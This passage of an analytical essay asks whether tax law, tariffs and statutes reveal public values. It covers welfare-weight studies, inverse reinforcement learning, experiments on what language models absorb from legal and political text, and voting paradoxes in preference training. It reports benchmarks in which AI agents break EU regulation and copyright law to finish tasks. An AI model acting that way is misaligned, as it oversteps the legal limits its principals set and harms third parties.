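The Netherlands offers a much better test, because a non-partisan forecasting bureau, the CPB, has calculated the effects of parties' election programmes at every national election since 1986. Parties voluntarily give it detailed tax and benefit proposals, knowing which elasticities it uses. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) used those elasticities to solve for the weights behind each of four parties' proposals at the 2002 election. The parties ranged from the Socialists on the left to the conservative liberals of the VVD on the right.

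As expected, all four parties gave the poor more weight than the rich, especially the two left-wing parties. But all four gave the most weight to middle-income people, more than to the working poor. The weight on the rich was close to zero and in most cases slightly negative.

Jacobs and colleagues repeated the calculation with elasticities 50% lower and 50% higher. The negative weight on the rich disappeared with the lower elasticities, but the weights rose from the poor to the middle in every version. The algebra explains why. For people below the top, the formula has extra terms for how fast tax rates change with income and how many people earn slightly more or slightly less. But if *e* is the same at all incomes, and we ignore people who enter or leave work altogether, every weight equals 1 plus *e* times a number that depends only on the tax schedule and the income distribution. Doubling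 *e* therefore doubles each weight's distance from 1 without changing the order of the weights. So a tax system can be decent evidence of which groups a policy favours even if it doesn't reliably show how much.

Even the order depends on the assumption that the parties designed their programmes to be the best possible by their own standards, and some details make this hard to believe. The Socialists proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely from families earning €90,000. The method turns this into a sudden rise and fall in the weights around that income, as if the party cared a great deal about families just below the line and very little about families just above it. More likely, someone wanted a simple rule and chose a round number. The Christian Democrats aimed more support at poor families, but their weights show no extra concern for the poor, because they withdrew the support so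 quickly as income rose.

The programmes were also very similar. By Jacobs and colleagues' measure, the Socialists' weights differed from those in the existing tax system by 14%, and the other parties' by between 2% and 5%. Dutch politicians may have agreed about fairness far more than their speeches suggested. But each party also started from existing law and would have to form a coalition with rivals after the election, so none had much reason to propose a new system. A party may also favour middle-income groups to win their votes. Jacobs and colleagues think political considerations like these explain most of what they found, so they call their results "political weights".

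They also consider explanations unrelated to votes. Politicians who think work is good for people's dignity may keep taxes on low earnings down to encourage it. This would wrongly count as a lack of concern for the poor, because in the method low tax rates at the bottom mean less money moved there from above.

### American taxes before and after 1986

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to U.S. federal taxes from 1979 to 2010. With *e* at 0.3, the richest 1% had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and weights were nearly equal up to the 80th percentile. Economists usually assume that weights fall much faster as income rises. One common assumption is that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, which would give the average member of the top 1% about 4% of the weight of a middle-income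 family.

Lockwood and Weinzierl point out that three beliefs cannot all be true: that tax law reflects the public's values, that the public shares economists' view of how people respond to taxes, and that the public cares much less about an extra dollar for the rich than for others. Someone who wants to keep the usual view of the rich and still treat tax law as a record of values has to suppose that Americans believed the elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to taxes, was between 1.0 and more than 1.4. That is well above the best available estimates, which run from 0.12 to 0.40.

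The formula above gives the same result for a single year. Lockwood and Weinzierl quote a calculation by the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who put the top American tax rate at 42.5%. This rate is right if *e* is 0.25 and top earners have a weight of 0.72, but also if *e* is 0.9 and they have a weight of almost zero.

The weights were not stable either. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered the top rate on earnings from 50% to 28%. With *a* held at 1.5 and *e* at 0.3, the formula gives a weight on the rich of 0.55 before the reform and about 0.83 after. One possibility is that Americans came to care more about the rich in the mid-1980s. Another is that legislators came to believe that high rates did more damage. If their belief about *e* had risen from 0.3 to 0.77, the same weight of 0.55 would explain both rates. This is plausible because influential research from around that time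 put the elasticity for top earners above 1.5, although later work lowered the estimate sharply. A third possibility is that values hardly changed. The reform also removed many deductions, so the real rate on high incomes before 1986 may have been well below the statutory 50%.

Lockwood and Weinzierl used the weights to estimate how much of their growth between 1979 and 2010 Americans would have given up for everyone's income to grow at the same rate. The weights from 2010 gave an estimate of 4.3%, and those from 1980 gave about three times as much. An AI system that learned how to weigh inequality from the tax code would therefore need to choose which year's code to use.

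### Weights as prices

The weights can also be read as costs, even if no one held them as values. In the working paper *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2014, final version 2020), Hendren treats each weight as the cost to the government of making someone at a given income one dollar better off. He estimated these costs from every US income tax return for 2012.

Giving a dollar to people at the bottom cost the government about $1.15, because some people changed how much they earned to qualify for a larger tax credit. Giving a dollar to people at the top through a tax cut cost only about $0.65, because they then reported more income and paid tax on it. Taking a dollar's worth of benefit from the poor could therefore make the rich better off by about $1.77 (1.15/0.65). These numbers are also the welfare weights that would make the tax system optimal, but Hendren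 uses them as an exchange rate. If a new policy would benefit the rich by $1.50 for every dollar it cost the poor, the government could do more for the rich by adjusting taxes instead, so the policy is inefficient regardless of how much one values benefits to the rich.

This use of the weights is more reliable than trying to infer values from them, because it depends on the true elasticity, not the one legislators believed. Estimates of the true elasticity are still uncertain, though, and Hendren's weights spread out or bunch together as he varies it between 0.1 and 0.5. A price also doesn't measure preferences, so the weight of 1.15 at the bottom could reflect how Americans fill in tax returns and have no bearing on how much anyone cares about the poor.

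### Lobbying and the general welfare

All of these studies suppose that policy-makers are trying to do well by the public, in some sense. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman dropped that assumption in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of how governments set tariffs. The government in their model wants two things, campaign contributions and the general welfare, and industries with a lobby offer it contributions in return for protection from imports. If *C* is contributions, *W* is the total welfare of the population in dollars, and β is the weight on welfare, the government maximises

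β*W* + (1 − β)*C*.

The model predicts that an organised industry will get more protection if its output is large compared with imports, because it then gains more from each rise in price. It will get less if buyers respond strongly to price, because a tariff then does more harm. How steeply protection rises with the industry's gain depends on β. If industries with a lot to gain still get little protection, the government must care a lot about welfare.

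Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi estimated the model in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1999), using 1983 data on American industries. They looked at quotas and other non-tariff barriers because international agreements limit how freely a government can set tariffs. The pattern of protection fitted the model's predictions, but they estimated β at about 0.98.

This puzzled economists, because it is hard to reconcile with the existence of lobbying. At that weight, the government would demand 0.98/0.02, or $49, in contributions for every dollar of harm to the public. An import quota that cost the country $100 million would require contributions of nearly $5 billion, far more than the industry could gain from it. Yet the United States had many costly quotas in 1983, and industries spent only modest sums on politics. Those modest sums suggest that the government sold protection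 cheaply and cared little about welfare, but the low protection most industries got suggests that it cared about almost nothing except welfare. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates also implied that lobbies represented more than four-fifths of the population, which fits poorly with Olson's point that large groups seldom organise.

A likely explanation is that the model counts anything that holds protection down as public spirit. For example, carmakers lobby against quotas on the steel they buy, but the basic model has no firms that use imported materials. Threats of retaliation from foreign governments and some legislators' belief in free trade also hold protection down. A government that responded only to pressure could produce the same pattern if enough of that pressure came from opponents of protection. So an error about *how* officials decide can do even more damage than an error about what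 they believe, and the model can fit the data well despite it.

### Goals and mistakes

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to have machines learn goals by watching people. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system learns how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the reward from the behaviour of someone assumed to be acting optimally.

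Ng and Russell showed that behaviour alone never identifies a single reward that explains it. If the reward is zero in every situation, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Many less trivial rewards fit as well. A commuter who always takes the coast road may like the view, hate the tunnel or want to pass a particular bakery. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own, such as favouring the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends partly on the researcher's preferences.

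People also make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a "planner", the way a person turns what they want into what they do, errors included. Any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, trying to lose and playing well, or wanting nothing and moving the pieces by habit.

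Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not help, at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Some of the absurd combinations are about as short as any explanation can be. For example, one can describe what a person does and then assume that they want to do exactly that. A realistic account of human goals and weaknesses is much longer.

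The 50% tax rate raises the same problem. If the true elasticity is 0.8, either legislators wanted to hurt top earners at a cost to everyone else, or they misjudged how people would respond. Nearly everyone would choose the second explanation, and they would probably be right. But they would choose it because they already believe, without any support from the tax code, that legislators get economics wrong more often than they want to throw money away.

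Learning goals from behaviour is still possible under the theorem. People do it every day because they share a rough sense of what others want and which mistakes are common. An AI could be given the same assumptions or learn them from other writing, but it would then be interpreting the law using values from elsewhere, so the law could not be the foundation that Nay hoped for.

### Can other evidence separate values from beliefs?

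Comparing jurisdictions is often the best way to infer public opinion from laws. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014), Olivier Bargain and colleagues applied the inverse method to 17 European countries and the United States, using elasticities they estimated from the same data. Lockwood and Weinzierl describe the American weights as quite flat across incomes compared with those in many of the European countries. The comparison is useful if officials in each country have accurate beliefs about how their own citizens respond to taxes and benefits.

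If we don't know what officials believed, though, more jurisdictions are no help. The formula for top earners can be rearranged as

(1 − *g*)/*e* = *a* · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The researcher can observe everything on the right, which gives the ratio on the left but not *g* and *e* separately. Take two states with *a* at 1.5, one with a top rate of 50% and the other with 40%. The ratios are 1.5 and 1. If both legislatures believed that *e* was 0.25, the second gave top earners more weight, 0.75 against 0.625. But if the second believed that *e* was 0.375, perhaps because its rich residents could easily move to a neighboring state, both legislatures gave top earners the same weight, 0.625. Observing a hundred more states wouldn't separate *g* from *e*, even if every state had the same weight and the same belief, because the researcher would only observe the same ratio a hundred times.

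Legislators' stated reasons are another possible source, and they can help show what a law is for. French legislation and debates might show whether legislators thought of health contributions as insurance or as a tax on the better-off, and so settle which of Bourguignon and Spadaro's calculations to use. Stated reasons are less reliable evidence of the weights. A legislator who wants lower taxes for the rich because he sympathises with them has a strong incentive to talk about investment and jobs instead, claiming a high *e* in place of a high *g*. In the Dutch case, the parties' speeches described a fierce conflict between rich and poor, while their budgets differed only slightly and favoured the middle. The speeches may have been insincere, or the method may miss what the parties wanted but could not get.

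The most promising remedy is independent evidence of what the decision-makers believed. The Dutch study comes closest to having such evidence, because the parties wrote their programmes knowing which elasticities the CPB would apply. They may not have accepted those figures. Left-wing politicians may privately think that the rich respond less than the CPB assumes, which would explain the negative weights in their programmes. But the parties' knowledge of the figures narrows the range of beliefs one can plausibly attribute to them.

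For the United States, Lockwood and Weinzierl found little similar evidence, and no survey that measured how strongly the public thinks people respond to taxes. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the effects of bills, has put the response at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 since 1978, and at 0.1 to 0.3 in its 2012 review. If legislators accepted the 2012 range, a top rate of 42.5% would imply a weight on top earners between about 0.67 and 0.89. That range is narrow enough to be informative, and a developer could narrow others in the same way by training a model on each bill and the official forecasts that accompanied it. The weights would still be those of whoever set the rate. Most Americans tell pollsters that high earners should pay more tax, which suggests that the public gives them a lower weight than the rate implies, although Lockwood and Weinzierl found signs that such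 answers depend on what people are told beforehand.

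## What do language models learn from legal and policy text?

A language model trained on a tax law may pick up something about what the public values. Economists who infer values from the same law write down their assumptions and solve an equation, but nobody writes down how the model does it, so researchers have to find out by testing the model after training.

### How law reaches a model

Most law enters a model during pre-training, the first and longest stage, when the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Kolt and colleagues note that these collections contain extensive case law, legislation, patents and legal treatises. In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues released the Pile of Law, an early purely legal collection of court opinions, contracts, statutes and agency rules. After pre-training, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further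 on a smaller set of texts, which can also include law.

Written specifications affect a model less directly, through the people or models that grade its answers during training. If a specification requires legal compliance, the graders mark down answers that seem unlawful. The model therefore learns from their interpretation of the law, which may differ from the statute. Some companies also run separate filters over a model's answers. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, uses a list of hazards based partly on legal categories such as violent crime and defamation.

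Finally, a system can retrieve a statute while answering and add the text to the model's input, without changing the model itself. A developer can delete a repealed statute from a database in a minute, but it stays in a trained model until someone retrains the model. Nay claims that a model tracking current law would update whenever the law did, which is therefore much easier to achieve with retrieval than with training.

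### Knowing the law and following it

In pre-training, a model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, where the loss for each word is −log *p*. If a statute says that a thief "shall be liable to imprisonment", a model that gives "imprisonment" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, regardless of whether either model would help someone steal.

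The training text also contains ransom notes and court decisions that later courts overruled. A model that predicts American case law well can continue both an 1896 opinion that upholds racial segregation and a 1954 opinion that rejects it, though it cannot have adopted both positions as goals.

Nay and Daily hope that training on law will give models "generalizable knowledge of policy goals", much as filling in the blank in "___ grow on trees" teaches a model that apples and pears are related. Models could plausibly gain this knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral categories in a model's internal activity even though nobody trained it on moral labels. But a model could know what goals a policy serves without adopting those goals itself.

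Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as write answers, show that a model can know a rule without following it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break EU law in six areas while carrying out harmless requests. Adding the text of the relevant regulation to the input helped but did not guarantee compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) similarly reports that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such conflicts, which draws on texts such as the GDPR and checks whether agents follow the rules at every step.

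Legal text can still make a model's answers much less harmful. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Each model answered, received articles of the French penal code on the relevant kind of offence, used them to criticise its answer, and then revised it. The paper compared this method with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers using general written principles. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5, acting as judge, rated harmful.

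| Model | First answer | After general principles | After penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the law. The researchers chose articles to match the theme of each prompt, so the legal text was more relevant than general principles would usually be. They also told the models to remove anything harmful or unethical, even if it was legal. A page from a company handbook on the same theme might have worked as well. The penal code was only in the models' input, so the experiment measures how models use a law they are given, not what they learn from training on it.

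### Nay and Daily's stock-market test

Nay and Daily's own demonstration was a system for investors. Every day, it predicted which pending bills were relevant to each listed US company and whether they would help or hurt it. It also predicted how significant each bill was for companies generally and how likely the bill was to pass. Its four models trained on more than a million labels.

Nay and Daily used elections to test the predictions. They labelled each bill Democratic or Republican according to its sponsors, then ranked companies by how much each party's bills would help them. For each party, they built an index that combined purchases of shares in the top-ranked companies with bets against the bottom-ranked ones, and rebalanced it every two weeks. If the predictions were good, the Democratic index should rise whenever investors thought a Democratic victory had become more likely.

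Suppose the favoured companies would gain 10 percentage points on the others if the Democrats won, and nothing if they lost. If investors raised the Democrats' chances from 50% to 70%, the index should rise by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. An index can therefore move because the odds changed or because investors revised their estimate of the effect. Nay and Daily do not try to separate the two.

The 2016 test was a simulation run afterwards, using only the data available on each date. The Republican index did better than the Democratic one before the election and especially just after it, when the Republicans had won the presidency and kept both chambers of Congress. The 2020 test ran live, and investors traded billions of dollars in products based on the indices. The Democratic index pulled ahead on 19 March and accelerated after 8 June. The Democrats later won the presidency and both chambers.

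The live test is more convincing because nobody could adjust the system to fit a result that had not happened yet. The jump after the 2016 election is also informative because the result surprised most forecasters. But two elections are a very small sample, and 19 March 2020 fell in the middle of the pandemic crash. An index that happened to hold software companies and bet against oil companies would have done well that spring whatever investors thought about the election. Nay and Daily's interpretation requires the indices to be independent of such forces, but Nay and Daily don't compare the indices with a simpler portfolio, such as one that buys solar companies and bets against coal companies.

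Even a perfect result would show only that the system can predict how policies affect companies. For example, it should predict that a bill to cap the price of insulin will hurt the manufacturer, and that prediction is equally correct whether nine in ten citizens support the cap or one in ten. Forecasting whether a bill will pass comes closer to predicting public opinion, but the system is still predicting what legislators will do.

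Nay and Daily partly concede this by claiming only "comprehension" for their system, not "understanding". They also propose an experiment in which a developer would train a model on enforcement manuals and the exams that human financial advisers must pass, then train it to build investment portfolios. If the legal training had a lasting effect, this model would break the rules less often than an otherwise identical model without that training. The comparison would provide evidence about conduct, which the stock-market test does not.

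### Does political text change a model's opinions?

Training a model only to predict the words in politically slanted text can change which political views it expresses by default, even though prediction does not require adopting those views. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pre-training of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale of social views where lower is more liberal.

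In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) used text closer to policy, about 87,000 speeches from the European Parliament. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the speeches of each of five party groups. Each copy then answered a 22-item questionnaire for which the parties' positions were known. The copies trained on Green and far-right speeches matched their parties' positions well. The copy trained on speeches from the centre-right European People's Party did not, although that group had the most speeches.

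Chalkidis and Brandl suspect that this is because the People's Party is a broad alliance whose members disagree. If so, statutes may also be poor training material, because they are often compromises between parties that disagree even more. The results also depended on how the researchers scored the answers. The models sometimes chose "completely agree" and then argued the opposite, so Chalkidis and Brandl had to classify the arguments by hand.

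Newer experiments suggest that an ideology learned from one subject can spread to others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys to test versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow topics. Models trained on left-coded material about economics or music also shifted substantially on gun policy, family and sexual harassment. Developers rely on this kind of spread when they want a model to apply the values behind a statute to cases the statute doesn't mention. But it could also carry the preferences of whoever shaped the statute into areas they never legislated on. Political text may also affect how models respond to different users. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models yielded more readily to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, and that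 changing the political text used to adapt the models could substantially alter this pattern.

*ParliaBench* (2025) also fine-tuned five models on parliamentary speech, but it tested whether the speeches they wrote sounded authentic for a given party. All five models improved on one measure of authenticity, and four improved on another. This is evidence that the models became better at imitation, but a model can write a convincing speech for any party without changing its answer when asked what the policy should be.

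In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared existing models with the text they were trained on. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training collections and used language models to classify the documents' political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3, although only around 5% of the pre-training documents had a clear leaning. The researchers then asked versions of three open models about 239 policy statements, 2,160 times per statement with different wordings. The average correlation between the positions in a collection and those of the model trained on it was 0.88.

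But each of those correlations is based on only eight policy issues. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically reliable, and the one for the model Pythia was 0.66. Asking each question thousands of times makes a model's answer more precise but does not add issues. Ceron and colleagues also warn that a correlation cannot show that changing the data would change the model.

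In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models for their views on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Pollsters had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. The researchers also searched training data for documents about the cases and had a model score how far each document supported the ruling. The views of two versions of the open model OLMo correlated with those in their own training data at 0.63 and 0.57, while most of the eight models had no significant correlation with surveyed opinion. However, finding one correlation significant and another insignificant does not prove that the two differ. Llama 3 70B's views correlated at 0.53 with a close substitute for its training data and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a gap that could easily be chance.

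One of the cases shows why a ruling is weak evidence of public values. In 2020, the Court decided that New York could not enforce its pandemic limits on religious gatherings. In the survey, 53.6% of respondents agreed that states could not ban such gatherings, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. A model that learned only the ruling would learn nothing about this division. The documents that Xu and colleagues found were about legal disputes but could include news and commentary as well as law, so a model that absorbed its views from them may have learned from journalists rather than the Court.

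### Does a model separate "legal" from "right"?

A model that treats law as evidence should still be able to say that a lawful act is wrong. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) scores answers about legality and morality separately. It tests legality with questions such as whether an 18-year-old may drink alcohol, and gives full marks to a model that recognises that the law differs between countries. It tests morality with questions such as whether it is okay to kill someone. A model could do well on both and still confuse legality with morality, because hardly anyone thinks that killing is legal but wrong. A better test would ask whether the same act is legal and whether it is wrong, using acts such as breaking a promise to a friend, which is usually legal.

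Legal decisions sometimes require a partly moral judgement, as when a court decides what is "reasonable". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to difficult questions of this kind. The models' answers tended to agree with people's, but they varied much less and seemed to favour governments and corporations more. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairs. If developers have models fill gaps in instructions with standards like reasonableness, as Nay suggests, the models may apply one narrow version of a standard that people apply in many different ways.

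### Whose opinions do models express?

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by language models of the time with those of US demographic groups. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they found substantial differences, and people aged 65 or over were among the groups the models represented least well. Describing a group to the model and asking it to answer accordingly improved the match only modestly.

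Later studies have looked at more stages of training and more countries. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested the reward models used in preference training and found that they consistently favoured the opinions of some groups over others. A chatbot's opinions can therefore come from the people who compared its answers as well as from the text it was trained on. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models were closer to opinion in countries such as the United States and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. They were also closer to present-day opinion than to past opinion, despite the old laws in their training data.

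*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the newest of these studies, tested whether Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict how groups differ from the national figure in recent surveys. This question is more useful than the earlier ones for learning about the public. The models got the direction right for about 79–83% of the 382 differences that were too large to be sampling noise, counting a prediction equal to the national figure as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%.

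Predicting a group's opinion is different from answering as its members would. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol play a varied set of invented Americans. On three of five survey questions, 97–100% of these characters gave the same answer. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in earlier work, in which models came close to the average opinion but missed much of the variation around it. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes in how researchers asked a question greatly changed the answers.

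Current models already predict many differences between groups from their other training data, including surveys and news. So to show that law is a useful source of public values, a researcher would have to show that adding legal text improves those predictions.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of law

None of these studies isolates the values a model learns from policy text. The fine-tuning experiments used speeches or partisan writing, the correlational studies don't separate legal text from everything else on the web, and the compliance tests measure behavior rather than values.

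A better experiment would start with two copies of one model and several hundred statutes from an invented country. The first copy would train on statutes that favour tenants, workers and borrowers. The second would train on the same statutes with each rule reversed, so that a landlord who must give 60 days' notice in the first set could evict a tenant in five days in the second. Since the topics, length and legal style would be the same, any consistent difference between the copies would come from whom the laws favour. The researcher would then ask both copies three kinds of question.

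| Question | What a difference between the copies would show |
|---|---|
| What does the law require? | The model learned the law's content |
| What do most people in this country want? | The model treats law as evidence of opinion |
| What should the rule be? | The model adopted the law's position |

If the first copy estimates that 65% of the country wants strong protection for tenants and the second estimates 45%, the direction of the law has moved the estimate by 20 points. To find out whether the model had learned a value and not just a list of preferences, the researcher would ask about subjects the statutes never mention, such as how a school should treat a pupil who breaks a rule. Some questions should pose realistic decisions, because *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found that eight models expressed a wider range of values, and expressed them more strongly, in role-play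 scenarios than in reply to direct political questions.

The same design could test how models treat old and conflicting laws. If another copy trained on the tenant statutes with a note that the legislature had repealed all of them 50 years ago, its estimate of current opinion should change much less. If half the country's provinces had one version of the statutes and half had the other, a sensible model would estimate different opinions in each half instead of averaging them.

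An invented country has no real public, so this would show how a model uses law but not whether its conclusions are right. To test that, the researcher would need real statutes and polls on the same policies, with plenty of cases where the two disagree. Lax and Phillips found many such cases in the American states. The researcher would train one copy of a model on a state's laws and another on the same amount of its local news, then check whose answers came closer to the polls. An open model such as OLMo would suit this best, because the researcher could check which of the laws and polls were already in its public training data.

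## Can any rule combine values that conflict?

Even if a model could learn exactly what every citizen wants, its developer would still have to decide how to combine those preferences. This is aggregation, the third of Baum's decisions. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of this problem, dates from the eighteenth century.

### A voting cycle

A city has three equal groups of residents and three possible budgets for a flood barrier.

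| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Low | Medium | High |
| Group 2 | Medium | High | Low |
| Group 3 | High | Low | Medium |

Group 3 wants a barrier that will hold, and thinks a medium one would waste money without keeping the water out. Groups 1 and 3 prefer low to medium, groups 1 and 2 prefer medium to high, and groups 2 and 3 prefer high to low. Whichever budget the city adopts, there is another that two-thirds of its residents prefer.

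The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Each group has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences do not form a ranking. If "what the city wants" means a budget that no majority would exchange for another, no budget qualifies. A cycle also gives power to whoever controls the agenda, like the committee chair who led three legislators from N to K.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better than majority voting. He looked for one that turns people's rankings into a single social ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

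1. The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
4. There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the result always follows.
5. The order of any two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and two people. Majority voting fails the second, as the flood barrier example shows. The Borda count fails the fifth. It gives points by rank, so with three options each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

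If 55 of 100 people rank A over B over C and the other 45 rank B over C over A, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. B wins, although 55 people prefer A to B. If the 45 then change their minds about C and rank B over A over C, A wins with 155 points to B's 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem. With three or more, the theorem rules out only a procedure that meets them for every possible set of rankings, and many sets cause no difficulty. Arrow himself called his conditions value judgements, so people can reasonably give one up. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent.

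The fifth condition is usually the one to give up. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that procedures which use only rankings generally have to relax it to avoid giving some people a dictator's power or a veto. Another good reason to relax it is that it forbids using some evidence of how strongly people feel. If 45 people rank A below even C, for example, that is some evidence that they strongly dislike A. Developers can therefore combine values without paradox, but they have to choose which condition to give up, and people who disagree about that choice can disagree about the result.

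### Do real preferences cycle?

A common reply to Arrow is that real preferences have enough structure to prevent cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option.

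In the flood example, group 3 breaks this pattern by putting the medium budget last. If it ranked high over medium over low, the medium budget would beat both of the others. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that rearranging the budgets along the line would not help. The pattern requires that the middle of three options be no one's last choice, and here each budget is some group's last choice.

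Many political questions, such as how high to set a tax, are roughly of this kind, which may help explain why real legislatures are as stable as Farber and Frickey say. The reply is weaker when options differ in several ways at once. A bill may combine taxes, defence and farming, and a chatbot's answers differ in length, tone, caution and political slant, so the options often can't be placed on a single line.

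Even without cycles, someone has to choose a rule. The 100 people have single-peaked preferences, with B in the middle, and majority voting ranks A first, B second and C third, but the Borda count picks B. Both rules are reasonable, and the structure of the preferences doesn't show which one to use.

When majorities do cycle, the choice of rule can matter even more. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

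| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

Each of the three options wins under a different well-known rule. C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by dropping its narrowest majority, A's 12–11 lead over B, which leaves B first.

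### Comparing how much people care

Arrow's procedures use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Suppose people could rate options on a common scale, so that their satisfaction could be added. The table gives two sets of ratings for the same 100 people.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each of the 55 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: each of the 45 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
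| **Case 1: total** | **550** | **945** | **180** |
| Case 2: each of the 55 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: each of the 45 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Case 2: total** | **910** | **505** | **405** |

The rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings must choose the same option both times. But B has the highest total in the first case and A in the second.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for adding up people's ratings. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and society both choose consistently between risky prospects, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, which require a judgement about how much one person's gain matters compared with another's.

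Amartya Sen showed that such judgements are essential, because numerical ratings don't escape Arrow's result if each person has a private scale. In the first case, multiplying all the ratings of the 55 by ten would leave their preferences unchanged but make A the winner, by 5,500 to 5,400. We can add up people's gains and losses if we can compare them. If we can compare only how well off people are, we can still choose the option that is best for whoever does worst.

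Governments make comparisons of this kind when they set taxes, and welfare weights can be used to infer them, though not very reliably. Asking people to rate how much they care is not an easy solution either, because anyone who knows that the developer will add up the ratings has a reason to exaggerate.

### Preference training as a voting rule

A developer who uses preference training has already chosen a rule for combining conflicting values, often without noticing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

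The standard reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). It assumes that the share of people who prefer *y* to another answer *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores imply an even split, and a lead of one point implies that 73% prefer *y*. Training finds the scores that best fit people's comparisons. This makes sense if everyone wants the same thing and their comparisons differ only because of occasional mistakes. When people really disagree, the scores represent the preferences of what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical user".

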